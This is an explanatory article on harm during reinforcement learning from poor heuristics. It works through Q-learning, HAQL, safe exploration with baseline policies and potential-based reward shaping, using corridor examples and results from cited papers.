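# Harm during learning from poor heuristics, and safe exploration with baseline policies

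## Q-learning, guidance and the kinds of harm during learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the learner, finds out how to act by trial and error rather than by being told which action was right. The learner acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time.

Trial and error can take very long, so designers often supply guidance. This can be a heuristic (a rule of thumb about which actions are good), recorded examples, or a teacher that suggests actions or takes them in the learner's place. Good guidance speeds learning, but wrong guidance can waste time, reduce reward or damage equipment during training, even if the learner ends up doing the task very well. Researchers who study safe exploration look for ways to limit these losses. Many of their methods rely on a baseline policy, an existing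 and usually imperfect way of doing the task, which can take over when the learner gets into trouble.

In much of machine learning, mistakes made during training do not matter, because only the finished system is used. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore pointed out in *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey from 1996, that a reinforcement learner is often judged while it is still learning. Mistakes during training matter for a robot that trains on a real floor, but much less for a learner that trains only in a simulator.

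### A corridor with five squares

This example adapts a small grid world from Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024). A robot moves along a corridor of five squares, which are, from left to right: a staircase, A, B, C and a charging dock. The state is the square the robot is on, and its two actions are left and right. Entering the dock gives a reward of 1, and every other step gives 0. The episode ends when the robot reaches either end of the corridor, and a new one begins. A policy is a rule for which action to take in each state, and the best policy here is to always go right.

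The learner tries to maximise the return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, going right is worth 1 from C, 0.9 from B and 0.81 from A, because the dock is one, two or three steps away. With γ = 0, only the last step into the dock has any value. With γ = 1, going left from B is worth as much as going right, because the robot can go to A, come back and still collect the full reward.

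These numbers are Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a state is the estimated total future reward of taking that action and acting well afterwards.

### The Q-learning update

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, keeps a table with one Q-value for each pair of state and action. After each step the learner corrects a single entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

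Here s is the old state, a the action, r the reward and s′ the new state. The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The term in brackets is a new estimate (the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action) minus the old entry. The step size η, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that difference the learner adds to the old entry.

Suppose the robot has started every episode so far in square C and gone straight to the dock, often enough that the entry for "right" in C is 1 (after rounding) and every other entry is still 0. It now starts in B, moves right to C and receives no reward. The fresh estimate is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and the old entry is 0, so with η = 0.5 the new entry is 0.45. A second pass raises it to 0.45 + 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.45) = 0.675, and further passes bring it close to 0.9.

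In the run shown in Murphy's overview, with η = 1, the value of the goal spreads back through the table one square per episode. C has its correct value after the first episode, B after the second, and A after the third. The learner learns nothing useful until it first reaches the dock by chance. Guidance could help most before then, but wrong guidance is also least likely to be overridden, because the table holds no evidence against it.

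### Random trial, slow and dangerous

A learner that always took the action with the highest current Q-value could settle for the first mediocre reward it found. The usual remedy is epsilon-greedy exploration, in which the learner picks an action at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the one that currently looks best. *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy's overview, gives an example with two actions and ε = 0.1. The worse-looking action gets 5% of the choices whether the estimates are 9 and 1 or 5.1 and 4.9, so an action that looks terrible gets as many trials as one that looks nearly the best. Designers often shrink ε towards zero as training proceeds, which is a form of annealing.

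Random actions chosen one step at a time also seldom take a learner far. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (Jin, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2018) describes a task that works like a combination lock. An episode has H steps. At each step of the first half, only one of A actions keeps the learner on the path, and any other action takes it off for the rest of the episode. Only a learner still on the path can collect reward in the second half. If all Q-values start at zero, they stay at zero until the learner happens to choose the right action at every step of the first half, and the chance of that in one episode is at most 1 in A^(H/2). With four actions and twenty steps, that is about one in a million.

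Better exploration removes the exponential wait. Jin and colleagues start every Q-value at its highest possible level and add a bonus that shrinks as the learner repeats an action in a given state, so the learner tends to choose the actions it has tried least. But the bonus measures only unfamiliarity, so a robot that explores this way would also try the staircase, probably early.

The second problem with random exploration is that it can be dangerous. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, observe that most exploration methods do not account for the risk of actions. Their recurring example is a helicopter learning to hover, which may crash repeatedly under epsilon-greedy exploration. They add that a learner with no outside knowledge must visit a bad state before it can label that state as bad.

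The corridor shows both parts of the danger. Suppose that falling down the stairs now gives a reward of −10. The robot has to fall at least once to learn this. After that, its table correctly favours "right" everywhere, but with ε = 0.1 it still steps left 5% of the time. If each episode starts in square A, the robot will fall in about 53 of every thousand episodes for as long as ε stays at 0.1.

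### Correct values, bad behaviour

None of those falls corrupts the table, because the update takes the maximum over next actions, whatever the robot actually does next. The learner can therefore estimate the value of acting well from the records of a robot that sometimes acts badly. Learning the value of one policy from actions chosen by another is called off-policy learning. It makes guidance convenient, because a teacher can choose the actions while Q-learning estimates their values. However, the learner still needs to try every action in every state repeatedly, which won't happen if the teacher always follows the same route.

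Off-policy learning is also why a good final policy is no evidence that training was harmless. In a textbook exercise called cliff walking, a learner must cross a grid along the edge of a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1, and stepping off gives −100 and sends the learner back to the start. Q-learning finds the shortest path, right along the edge, but with ε = 0.1 it keeps falling off. A related method, Sarsa, replaces the maximum in Q-learning's update with the value of the action the learner actually takes next, so its estimates account for its own random steps. Sarsa settles on a longer route away from the edge and collects more reward during training. If exploration is switched off at the end, Q-learning has the better policy, so comparing only the finished policies would wrongly suggest that Q-learning did less harm during training.

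The separation between values and behaviour holds when the values are stored in a table. Large problems need a neural network or some other approximation instead, and bad behaviour can then damage the values as well. Murphy's overview illustrates this with a seven-state example in which every reward is zero, so the correct values are all zero, yet the estimates grow without limit when the data come from a policy that behaves very differently from the one being evaluated. Researchers have since found partial remedies, such as computing new estimates from an older, frozen copy of the network. In guided learning, a teacher whose behaviour is far from good behaviour may therefore damage the learner's value estimates as well as waste time.

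### Four costs

Careless exploration or wrong guidance can harm a project in four ways: learning can take longer, the learner can lose reward during training, something can break, and the final policy can be worse. The first three count as harm during learning, whatever the quality of the final policy. A worse final policy is counted separately because the loss continues after training.

Slower learning is the harm that experimenters report most readily, though it is less well defined than it looks. Kaelbling and colleagues note that a proof of eventual convergence to the best policy is of little practical use, since a learner that quickly reaches 99% of the optimum may be preferable to one that reaches the optimum very late. Measuring learning speed therefore requires choosing how close to the optimum is close enough. They also warn that an algorithm that reaches the optimum as fast as possible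 may incur unnecessarily large penalties on the way.

Lost reward has a standard measure, regret: the total reward lost during learning compared with acting optimally from the start. For a run of K episodes, Jin and colleagues write it as

Regret(K) = Σ [ V*(xₖ) − V^πₖ(xₖ) ], summed over episodes k = 1 to K

where xₖ is the starting state of episode k, V* is the expected reward of the best policy from there, and V^πₖ is the expected reward of the policy the learner actually used. In the corridor, without discounting, the best policy earns 1 per episode. The epsilon-greedy robot with a correct table earns 0.42 on average, so a thousand episodes add about 579 to its regret.

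Damaging failures should be counted separately. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2012) defines an error state as one that ends the episode with damage to the learner or to anything else. In the paper's test tasks, these failures were car crashes, falling poles, helicopter crashes and bankrupt companies. A crash usually lowers the reward, but only by whatever amount the designer chose. If the penalty for a fall in the corridor is 1 instead of 10, the regret over a thousand episodes drops from about 579 to about 105, but the robot still falls 53 times. Some failures also end the training, which an average over many episodes does not show.

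Two invented learning curves show how much the kinds of harm during learning can differ. Both methods train for 1,000 episodes on a task where the best policy earns 100 per episode. The bold method averages −150 per episode for the first 100 episodes and 100 after that. The cautious method follows a mediocre guide and averages 60 per episode for the first 400 episodes and 95 after that.

| | Bold method | Cautious method |
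|---|---|---|
| Episodes before the average return passes 90 | 100 | 400 |
| Regret over 1,000 episodes | 25,000 | 19,000 |
| Crashes during training | 60 | 2 |
| Final return per episode | 100 | 95 |

The bold method learns faster and reaches a better final policy, but it has higher regret and more crashes. The ranking by regret depends on how many episodes are counted, because the cautious method keeps losing 5 per episode and its total regret passes the bold method's after episode 2,200. A paper that reports only one of these measures does not show how the methods compare on the others.

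### What outside knowledge can do

The survey by García and Fernández defines safe reinforcement learning as learning policies that maximise expected return in problems where it matters to "ensure reasonable system performance and/or respect safety constraints" during learning, deployment or both. This definition is wide enough to include a method that crashes freely in training but behaves well once deployed, so a method classed as safe may still cause harm during learning.

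García and Fernández's survey divides the field by what a method changes. Some methods change the goal, for instance by maximising the worst possible return instead of the average. Others keep the goal and change how the learner explores, using either a measure of risk or outside knowledge. The survey lists three uses of outside knowledge.

Initial knowledge fills in the learner's estimates before training starts. In reported grid-world experiments, a sensible choice of starting Q-values drastically cut the number of times the learner ran into obstacles. But the learner keeps exploring and reaches states that the initial knowledge did not cover, where it has no such protection. If that knowledge misses important states, the final policy may suffer too.

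Demonstrations provide more guidance. In the helicopter work of Pieter Abbeel and colleagues, a teacher flew the manoeuvres, and the program built a model of the helicopter's dynamics from the recordings and searched for a good policy inside the model. The real helicopter only had to fly the policy that this search produced. The learner can outperform its teacher this way, but the quality of the recordings heavily limits it, and it has no example to follow in situations that nobody demonstrated.

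The teacher advises the learner throughout training. Either the learner asks for help, typically when it is unsure, or the teacher steps in when it sees fit. García and Fernández note that the teacher may be a person or a simple controller and need not be an expert. This makes teachers easy to find, but it also means some of their advice will be wrong.

According to the survey, a teacher supports safe exploration by leading the learner towards promising states, which reduces the number of trials, and by supplying safe actions when catastrophe is near. It seems better to treat these as separate jobs because they require different qualities. A teacher used to speed up learning has to point towards high reward often enough to beat choosing actions at random. It can be reckless as long as crashes do little harm, and the learner should stop following it after outperforming it. A heuristic that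 only biases the choice of actions also serves to speed up learning.

A baseline policy used for protection can be slow and achieve little. In the corridor, for example, standing still would protect the learner well, though it would be useless for teaching it. The baseline must be able to act safely from the states in which it takes control, including difficult ones that it would never have entered by itself. It may also be needed long after the learner has begun to outperform it.

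García and Fernández's own algorithm, PI-SRL, uses one safe but suboptimal baseline policy in two ways. It first imitates the policy to get a starting point, and later calls on it when the learner strays into unfamiliar states. This is practical because many projects start with just one working controller, but a flaw in that controller can affect both what the learner copies and how it is rescued.

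## Heuristics that choose actions in Q-learning

A designer can build a heuristic into the rewards or value estimates of a Q-learner, or let it influence only the choice of actions. Heuristically Accelerated Q-learning (HAQL), which Reinaldo Bianchi, Carlos Ribeiro and Anna Costa introduced in 2004, uses the heuristic to help choose actions but not to update the Q-values. A wrong heuristic can keep the learner behaving badly for a very long time, but it need not make the final Q-values wrong, because Q-learning can learn correct values even when something else picks the actions. That is why limiting the heuristic to action choice looks like the safest option.

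### The selection rule

HAQL differs from Q-learning with epsilon-greedy exploration in one line, the one that chooses the action. Bianchi, Ribeiro and Costa, in *Heuristically Accelerated Reinforcement Learning*, a conference paper from 2012, give a rule that amounts to this:

- with probability 1 − ε, take the action a with the highest Q(s, a) + ξH(s, a)
- with probability ε, take a random action

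H(s, a) measures how strongly the heuristic favours action a in state s, and the designer sets the heuristic's influence with the weight ξ. After the step, the learner updates its table with the usual Q-learning rule, which does not include H.

H has to be large enough to change some choices. Bianchi and colleagues advise making it larger than the differences among the Q-values in a state, but otherwise as small as possible, to limit the error it can cause. They propose this formula:

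H(s, a) = max Q(s, ·) − Q(s, a) + η, if a is the action that the heuristic suggests

H(s, a) = 0, for every other action

Here η is a small positive margin, unrelated to the step size in the Q-learning update. In the paper's example, three actions have values of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, the heuristic suggests the first, and η is 0.01. H for the first action is then 1.2 − 1.0 + 0.01 = 0.21, which raises its total to 1.21, just above the third action's 1.2.

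The suggestion can come from almost any source, including a person's rule of thumb, the solution to an earlier task, or the learner's own experience. *The use of heuristics to speedup Reinforcement Learning*, a 2004 technical report by Bianchi, Ribeiro and Costa, proposes, for example, that a robot record where it has hit walls and derive a heuristic that steers it away from them. The report also considers multiplying the Q-value by H instead of adding H. Multiplication fails when Q-values can be negative, because the same H may then make an action look better or worse.

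### Why evidence cannot overrule the suggestion

With a weight of 1, the total for the suggested action is

Q(s, a) + [ max Q(s, ·) − Q(s, a) + η ] = max Q(s, ·) + η

The suggested action's own Q-value cancels out of its total. Every other action has a total of at most max Q(s, ·), so a learner choosing greedily always picks the suggested action, whatever the table contains. Suppose that in the example above the first action turns out to be terrible and its Q-value falls from 1.0 to −50. H rises from 0.21 to 51.21, the total stays at 1.21, and the learner keeps choosing the action.

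The formula raises the suggested action's estimated value by exactly the amount it falls short of the best action's. If the heuristic is wrong, the learner therefore follows it on every move except random ones until the designer lowers the weight or changes the heuristic.

A small reduction in the weight can make a large difference. For a weight between 0 and 1, a little algebra shows that the suggested action wins only while

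max Q(s, ·) − Q(s, a) < ξη / (1 − ξ)

With η = 0.01 and a weight of 0.9, the learner chooses the suggested action if its estimated value is less than 0.09 below the highest estimate. At a weight of 0.5, the limit is 0.01. So even mild annealing lets the learner act on a clear difference between two actions once it appears in the Q-table.

Before the learner first reaches a distant reward, its Q-table may hold equal values for all actions in a state. The learner then picks the action the heuristic suggests at any weight above zero, so annealing the weight from 1 to 0.01 would not change which action it picks.

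The problem comes largely from always taking the action with the highest total. The 2012 paper also describes a version with Boltzmann exploration, in which actions with higher totals are more likely to be chosen and a temperature sets how random the choice is. With two actions whose Q-values are both zero, η = 0.01 and a temperature of 1, the learner would take the suggested action 50.25% of the time, so the heuristic would have almost no effect, whether it was right or wrong.

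### A reversed heuristic in a corridor

A corridor slightly longer than the earlier one shows how much harm a wrong suggestion can do. It has six squares, numbered 0 to 5. The robot starts in square 0 with a wall to its left, so moving left leaves it where it is. The only reward is in square 5. All Q-values start at zero, and ε is 0.1, so with two actions the robot makes the suggested move 95% of the time and the opposite move 5%.

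Let p be the chance of moving right, and let Tₖ be the expected number of steps to get from square k to square k + 1. From square 0 the robot simply tries until it succeeds, so T₀ = 1/p. From any later square it may slip back, in which case it has to return before trying again. This gives

Tₖ = [ 1 + (1 − p) Tₖ₋₁ ] / p

The sum of T₀ to T₄ is the expected time to the first reward.

| Guidance | Chance of moving right | Expected steps to first reward |
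|---|---|---|
| Correct heuristic ("go right") | 0.95 | 5.5 |
| None, so random moves | 0.50 | 30 |
| Reversed heuristic ("go left") | 0.05 | 2.9 million |

Under the reversed heuristic, the five terms are 20, 400, 7,620, 144,800 and 2,751,220. Each square takes about nineteen times as long as the one before, because the robot moves back nineteen times for every step forward. The correct heuristic saves about 25 steps compared with random moves. At one move per second, the robot would need on average half a minute with random moves and 34 days with the reversed heuristic.

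If the weight stays at 1, finding the reward does not help the agent find it again. The table now holds a positive value for moving right from square 4, but H grows to match it, so the agent takes another 2.9 million steps on average to reach the next reward.

A weight of 0.9 gives a different result after the first reward. With a step size of 0.5, a discount factor of 0.9 and η = 0.01, the entry for moving right from square 4 rises to 0.5, above the limit of 0.09, so the robot goes right whenever it reaches that square. The second reward then takes about 153,000 steps and the third about 8,000. Almost all the harm comes before the first reward, when annealing has no effect.

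This corridor is an extreme case in some ways, because the heuristic is wrong in every square, the agent cannot detect the reward from a distance, and each mistake undoes one step of progress. A heuristic that was wrong only in square 2 would cause a much shorter wait. But five steps is very short, and in a corridor of ten squares the same calculation would give a wait of about 380 billion steps.

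### What the theorems guarantee

The 2012 paper proves that the learner's value estimates converge to the correct values with probability one. The theorem assumes a deterministic environment with finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards, bounded H, a discount factor below 1, and a learner that tries every action in every state infinitely often. H does not appear in the update, so it can affect convergence only by changing which actions the learner tries, and with epsilon-greedy exploration the learner keeps trying all of them.

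The assumption of a deterministic environment excludes a robot whose wheels sometimes slip. The result may not need this assumption, because Q-learning also converges in random environments if the step size shrinks suitably, and the same argument about H would apply. The assumption of finitely many states excludes both of the paper's experiments, which use continuous positions and speeds and an approximation instead of a table.

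The requirement of infinite visits is a bigger problem in practice. The corridor satisfies every condition of the theorem, because the robot has at least a 5% chance of making each move in each square, so its table will eventually become correct even with the reversed heuristic at full weight. But the theorem gives no limit on how long this takes. It also covers only the values, not the robot's choice of moves, and a robot with a perfect table would still go left 95% of the time.

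The 2004 report is more explicit about the need to remove a bad heuristic. It states that an unsuitable heuristic delays learning but does not prevent convergence. Its proof relies on the heuristic's influence ending while the step size is still large enough for learning to continue. Ordinary Q-learning can then recover, because the values the heuristic has left in the table are only an unusual starting point.

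In the report, Bianchi and colleagues also consider deadlock, in which the learner repeats one action in one state. They argue that if the action is bad, its value will keep falling until a bounded heuristic can no longer make up the difference. This holds for a fixed bonus that is small enough. In the corridor with a discount factor of 0.9, moving right from square 4 is worth 1 and moving left is worth 0.81. That difference of 0.19 would eventually outweigh a fixed bonus of 0.1 for moving left, but not a bonus of 0.5. At the wall, the two moves differ by only 0.07, so even the bonus of 0.1 would keep the robot there permanently, apart from its random moves.

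The argument fails for the proposed formula at full weight, because H grows as the value falls. The same report later acknowledges this for a state in which one action ends the episode with the maximum reward and the other earns the minimum. According to the report, learning cannot remove the influence of a bad heuristic there, and the system will converge only after running long enough without the heuristic.

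### A loss bound as wide as the range of values

The 2012 paper also limits the loss that a heuristic can cause. It defines the loss in a state as the estimated value of the best action minus the estimated value of the suggested one:

L(s) = Q(s, best action) − Q(s, suggested action)

When the exponent that the paper allows on H is 1, the loss is at most ξ(h_max − h_min), where h_max and h_min are the largest and smallest values H can take. This follows almost directly from the selection rule, since the heuristic cannot make an action win if the action trails by more than the bonus. With the proposed formula for H, the bound becomes

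L(s) ≤ ξ [ (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ) + η ]

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the discount factor is 0.99 and the weight is 1, the bound is 100 plus η. This bound adds no information, because values in such a task range from 0 to 100 (a reward of 1 at every step forever), so no heuristic can reduce the value by more than 100.

For weights below 1, the limit derived earlier is much tighter than the theorem's. At a weight of 0.5 with η = 0.01, the theorem allows a loss of about 50, but the agent takes the suggested action only if its estimated value is at most 0.01 below the highest estimate.

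Even a tight bound of this kind would miss most of the harm, because it compares the learner's current estimates for a single choice. At the start of training in the corridor, all the estimates are zero, so the loss by this definition is also zero, even though the robot is about to spend millions of steps near the wall, which regret would reflect.

### Experiments with helpful heuristics

The 2012 paper tests heuristics that its authors expected to work. In Mountain Car, a standard test problem, an underpowered car sits at the bottom of a valley and has to rock back and forth to reach the top of a hill. The learner can push left, push right or do nothing. The heuristic is to push in whichever direction the car is already moving. Bianchi and colleagues ran each method 30 times, with up to 500 episodes per run, and recorded the fewest steps the car took to reach the top.

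| Learning method | Best solution without heuristic (steps) | Best solution with heuristic (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning (HAQL when it has the heuristic) | 430 | 115 |
| Sarsa(λ) | 171 | 119 |
| Q(λ) | 123 | 107 |

HAQL also found its best solution sooner, after an average of 7 seconds of computing compared with 31 for Q-learning. In the earliest episodes, Q-learning needed more than 2,000 steps to reach the top, so the heuristic saved many unproductive steps.

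It is less clear how much of this is due to learning. The authors say the heuristic is not a complete solution, but pushing with the motion adds energy on every swing, which is most of what the task requires. They also used the formula for H above, which at full weight makes HAQL follow the heuristic whenever it chooses greedily. The best HAQL solution varied by about one step between runs, compared with 45 for Q-learning. This would make sense if HAQL's result mostly reflected the heuristic's own performance.

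Plain Q-learning was also a weak method to compare HAQL against. Sarsa(λ) and Q(λ) use eligibility traces, which pass each new piece of information back to many earlier steps at once instead of just one. Q(λ) without any heuristic reached 123 steps, close to HAQL's 115, but took 24 seconds, so the heuristic's main advantage over this stronger method was speed.

The paper's second task, which gives more information about failures, is to balance a pole on a moving cart. An episode ends in failure when the pole tilts too far or the cart reaches the end of its track. The heuristic is to move the cart towards the side on which the pole is falling. Averaged over 100 trials, a learner without the heuristic first kept the pole up for 500,000 steps in episode 67, and a learner with it did so in episode 23. Since every earlier episode ended in failure, the heuristic prevented about 44 failures per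 trial.

### Navigation with an outdated table and a faulty map

Neither task in the 2012 paper includes a wrong heuristic. The robot navigation experiments in the 2004 report come closer to including one, though by accident. The robot can move in four directions through a simulated building of 25 by 25 squares with internal walls. It gets a reward of 10 at the goal and loses 1 when it hits a wall. HAQL builds a map of the walls from the learner's policy and works backwards from the goal to suggest a direction for each square.

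In one experiment, Bianchi and colleagues moved the goal after 5,000 episodes. HAQL used its map to compute suggestions for the new goal and adapted almost at once. Q-learning needed 7,121 steps if it erased its table and started again, and about 490,506 if it kept its old table.

The value estimates in the old table were useful until the goal moved, and then misleading. The experiment therefore measures the harm from misleading knowledge, though this knowledge was in the value estimates rather than in a heuristic. HAQL's suggestions could override the outdated values for the same reason that a wrong suggestion can override correct ones.

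In the other experiment, the robot explored with ordinary Q-learning for 100 episodes, and HAQL then built its map and began suggesting actions. According to the report, performance got worse at first because errors in the map made some suggestions wrong, but the learner soon ignored those suggestions and then improved much faster than Q-learning. With the proposed formula at a constant weight of 1, the learner could not have ignored them. The program must have lowered the weight, revised the heuristic or kept H fixed after computing it once, but the report does not specify which.

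The comparison also favours HAQL. Its method for building the map takes about 45 seconds and needs to know how each action moves the robot, which Q-learning does not need to know. The authors concluded that this map-building method was unsuitable and were looking for alternatives.

### A heuristic made of the worst actions

*Transferring knowledge as heuristics in reinforcement learning* (Bianchi, Celiberto and colleagues, 2015) contains the clearest test of a wrong heuristic. A learner was trained on ordinary Mountain Car, and what it learned was used to suggest actions in a harder version, where the car moves over a surface and has five actions. The method was Sarsa(λ) with the same kind of bonus for suggested actions as in HAQL, and each step gave a reward of −1.

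When the suggestions came from the best actions in the simpler task, the learner reached the top in under 1,000 steps from the start of training. Unguided Sarsa(λ) took 508 episodes to do as well. A second set of suggestions used the action with the lowest value in each sampled state.

With these worst-action suggestions, the learner did worse than unguided Sarsa(λ) for about the first 100 episodes. Bianchi and colleagues say that real learning began around episode 200. After that, the learner improved quickly and settled on a good solution sooner than the unguided one. They think the bad suggestions had taught it which actions to avoid. This is plausible, but they did not report a significance test for the comparison or check whether some other form of broad early exploration would have helped as much.

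A competing method, which adds the transferred knowledge directly to the value estimates, did much worse with misleading information, and its final performance stayed well below that of the unguided learner. This supports keeping a doubtful heuristic out of the value estimates, although the two methods received different kinds of misinformation (worst actions for one, inverted values for the other).

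A delay of 200 episodes is very mild compared with the corridor, probably for two reasons. One is that each step was penalized, so the suggested actions' values in the table soon fell as the car wasted time. The other is that the heuristic's weight was annealed, starting at 1 with a decay of 10⁻⁴ per episode, while η was 1. If this means that the weight was 0.99 after 100 episodes and 0.98 after 200, the learner could still choose a suggested action that it estimated to be up to 99 steps worse than the best one after 100 episodes, and up to 49 steps worse after 200. The designer's schedule would then have strongly affected when the learner recovered.

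Other tests in the article support this. The learner took longer to recover when the weight fell slowly. When the weight fell too fast, the learner ignored the suggestions almost immediately and behaved like ordinary Sarsa(λ), so it would also lose the benefit of good suggestions. The article credits Bianchi, Martins and colleagues (2014), in *Heuristically-accelerated multiagent reinforcement learning*, with the related finding that a learner takes longer to ignore misleading advice if the weight and margin never change.

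Bianchi and colleagues say their method is robust to misleading knowledge and, in the worst case, as efficient as the algorithm it builds on. This fairly describes the learner's final results, but their learning curve shows a loss in performance during learning. They also say they could not bound how long recovery takes.

This loss looks harmless in Mountain Car because nothing breaks and a simulated learner can run a thousand episodes in under twenty seconds. If the worst action in some states had been to drive off a ledge, the same 100 or 200 episodes could have included many crashes.

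### A weak heuristic for five episodes

A heuristic can also be poor without being misleading. *A Novel Update Mechanism for Q-Networks Based On Extreme Learning Machines* (Wilson, Minisci and Riccardi, 2020) used a heuristic to start two learners on a version of the pole-balancing task. Both learners estimated Q-values with a small neural network. One adjusted its network gradually in the standard way, and the other calculated its network's output weights by solving a set of linear equations. The second learner sometimes settled early on a very bad policy, and the heuristic was meant to prevent this.

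The heuristic alternated between pushing the cart left and right, regardless of what the pole was doing. Used alone, it earned 37 points per episode out of a possible 200. Wilson and colleagues used it to choose every action for the first five episodes and then switched it off. Both learners did better over the first 200 episodes when they started this way.

The heuristic probably helped because it supplied useful data. Alternating pushes keep the pole up for a while, so the learner encounters a series of nearly balanced positions before it starts relying on its own estimates. Both learners also stored past steps and trained on random samples of them, so the early data could keep helping after the heuristic stopped. Storing past steps could also prolong the effect of bad data, but Wilson and colleagues did not test a heuristic that made the pole fall faster.

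At 37 steps per episode, the heuristic was in control for only about 185 steps. A fixed cut-off like this is the simplest way to withdraw guidance. In the corridor, if the designer switched the reversed heuristic off after 100 steps and the robot then chose at random between equal values, the expected wait for the first reward would fall from 2.9 million steps to at most about 130.

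## Heuristics that change rewards or value estimates

HAQL uses its heuristic only to choose actions. Reward shaping, a more established approach, gives the learner extra reward for doing what the designer thinks is right. This changes what the learner maximises, so a mistake can harm the final policy as well as performance during training.

### A bonus that pays forever

Take the first corridor again, with a staircase, squares A, B and C, and a dock that gives a reward of 1. The discount factor is 0.9. To speed up learning, the designer adds a bonus of 0.5 for every step to the right. The robot can now shuttle between B and C and collect the bonus on every second step. Starting from B, this is worth

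0.5 + 0.9² × 0.5 + 0.9⁴ × 0.5 + … = 0.5 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 2.63

Going straight to the dock earns two bonuses and the reward, worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.85, which is less than the loop is worth. The best policy under the new rewards therefore never reaches the dock. A bonus below about 0.27 fixes this, but with a discount factor of 0.99 the bonus has to be below about 0.02.

Randløv and Alstrøm encountered this problem in 1998 with a learner trained to ride a bicycle to a goal. They added a shaping reward that seemed reasonable, but the learner kept collecting it by riding in a loop.

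### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids such loops. The designer gives each state a potential Φ(s), a number for how promising the state looks. Each step then earns a bonus of

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose A, B and C have potentials of 1, 2 and 3, and both ends of the corridor have 0. Moving from B to C adds 0.9 × 3 − 2 = 0.7 to the reward, and moving back subtracts 1.2. Starting from B and moving between B and C forever adds −2 to the discounted return. Going from B to the dock also adds −2, with 0.7 from the first step and a discounted −2.7 from the second.

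With potential-based shaping, each step adds the discounted potential of the new state, and the next step subtracts it. Only the starting state's potential is left over, so shaping adds −Φ(start) to the return of every policy. This can't change which policy is best, however wrong the potentials are.

This works only if states that end the episode have a potential of zero. If the designer gave the staircase a potential of 5, no later step would subtract it. Falling from A would then be worth 0.9 × 5 − 1 = 3.5, compared with 0.81 − 1 = −0.19 for walking to the dock.

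Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other bonus of this kind can make an inferior policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

### Shaping as a choice of starting values

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner can get the same effect without any bonuses, by starting its Q-values at the potentials. Compare two Q-learners with the same experience. One starts with a table of zeros and receives the bonuses. The other starts with Q(s, a) = Φ(s) and receives none. The term in brackets in the first learner's update is

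r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

= r + γ max [ Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′) ] − [ Q(s, a) + Φ(s) ]

The second line is the corresponding term for the second learner. Both tables change by the same amount at every step, so the second learner's values stay Φ(s) above the first's. Since Φ(s) doesn't depend on the action, both learners rank the actions in each state identically and behave the same way under epsilon-greedy exploration.

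A potential is therefore a first guess that experience gradually overwrites. Q-learning can reach the correct values from any starting table, but the table affects how long this takes and how the agent behaves while learning.

For example, suppose a robot starts every episode at a junction between two rooms. Its next step from the left room takes it to a dock and earns a reward of 1, while its next step from the right room takes it down a shaft and earns −1. The designer mistakenly gives the right room a high potential and every other state a potential of zero. The discount factor is 0.9, and the robot always takes the action with the higher Q-value and goes right if there is a tie.

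| Potential of the right room | Falls before switching (step size 0.5) | Falls before switching (step size 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 7 | 37 |
| 100 | 10 | 63 |

Going left is the best policy in every row, and the robot always learns it, as Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem guarantees. The theorem doesn't limit how many times the robot falls while it learns. The harm is still much milder than under HAQL with a reversed heuristic at full weight, because each fall lowers the estimate that caused it.

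Underrating the good option can be worse, because the learner then avoids it, whereas it keeps testing an option that it overrates. Suppose the left room has a potential of −10 and the right room has 0, with a step size of 0.5. After two falls the robot tries the left room once, and the estimate for going left drops to −4.5. The estimate for going right never drops below its true value of −0.9, so the robot goes back to choosing right and falling down the shaft. It needs four more visits to the left room to correct the error, and it will make them only through random exploration. With ε = 0.1 this happens in 5% of episodes, so the robot falls about 76 more times on average.

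### HuRL: a shorter horizon

Potential-based shaping doesn't always speed up learning, because the learner still has to work out the distant consequences of its actions. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a method called HuRL that also makes the learner look less far ahead. The heuristic h(s) is a guess at how much reward the learner can expect from state s onwards. HuRL changes both the reward and the discount factor:

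r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + (1 − λ)γ E[h(s′)]

γ̃ = λγ

E[h(s′)] is the average of h over the possible next states. The mixing weight λ ranges from 0, where the learner looks one step ahead and relies on h for everything after that, to 1, where it faces the original task. A learner with discount factor γ looks roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, so if γ is 0.99, setting λ to 0.95 shortens the horizon from 100 steps to about 17.

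With a perfect heuristic, this only helps. In the corridor, the true value of C is 1, so at λ = 0 a step from B to C gives an immediate reward of 0.9, which is the correct Q-value.

A wrong heuristic can bring back the endless loop. Cheng and colleagues show that HuRL is equivalent to potential-based shaping with a lower discount factor, and the guarantee for the original task no longer holds when the discount factor is lowered. Suppose h is 1 for square A and 0 everywhere else, and λ is 0.5. The robot earns 0.45 each time it enters A. From B, shuttling between A and B is worth 0.45 / (1 − 0.45²) ≈ 0.56, while going to the dock is worth 0.45, so the robot keeps shuttling. At λ = 0.6 the values are about 0.51 and 0.54, so it goes to the dock.

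Cheng and colleagues illustrate the choice of heuristic with a chain of ten states. The learner starts in state 3 and can move left or right, and the episode effectively stops at either end. With the original discount factor of 0.9, the best policy is always to go right. Halving the discount factor without any heuristic gives a short-sighted policy that doesn't always go right.

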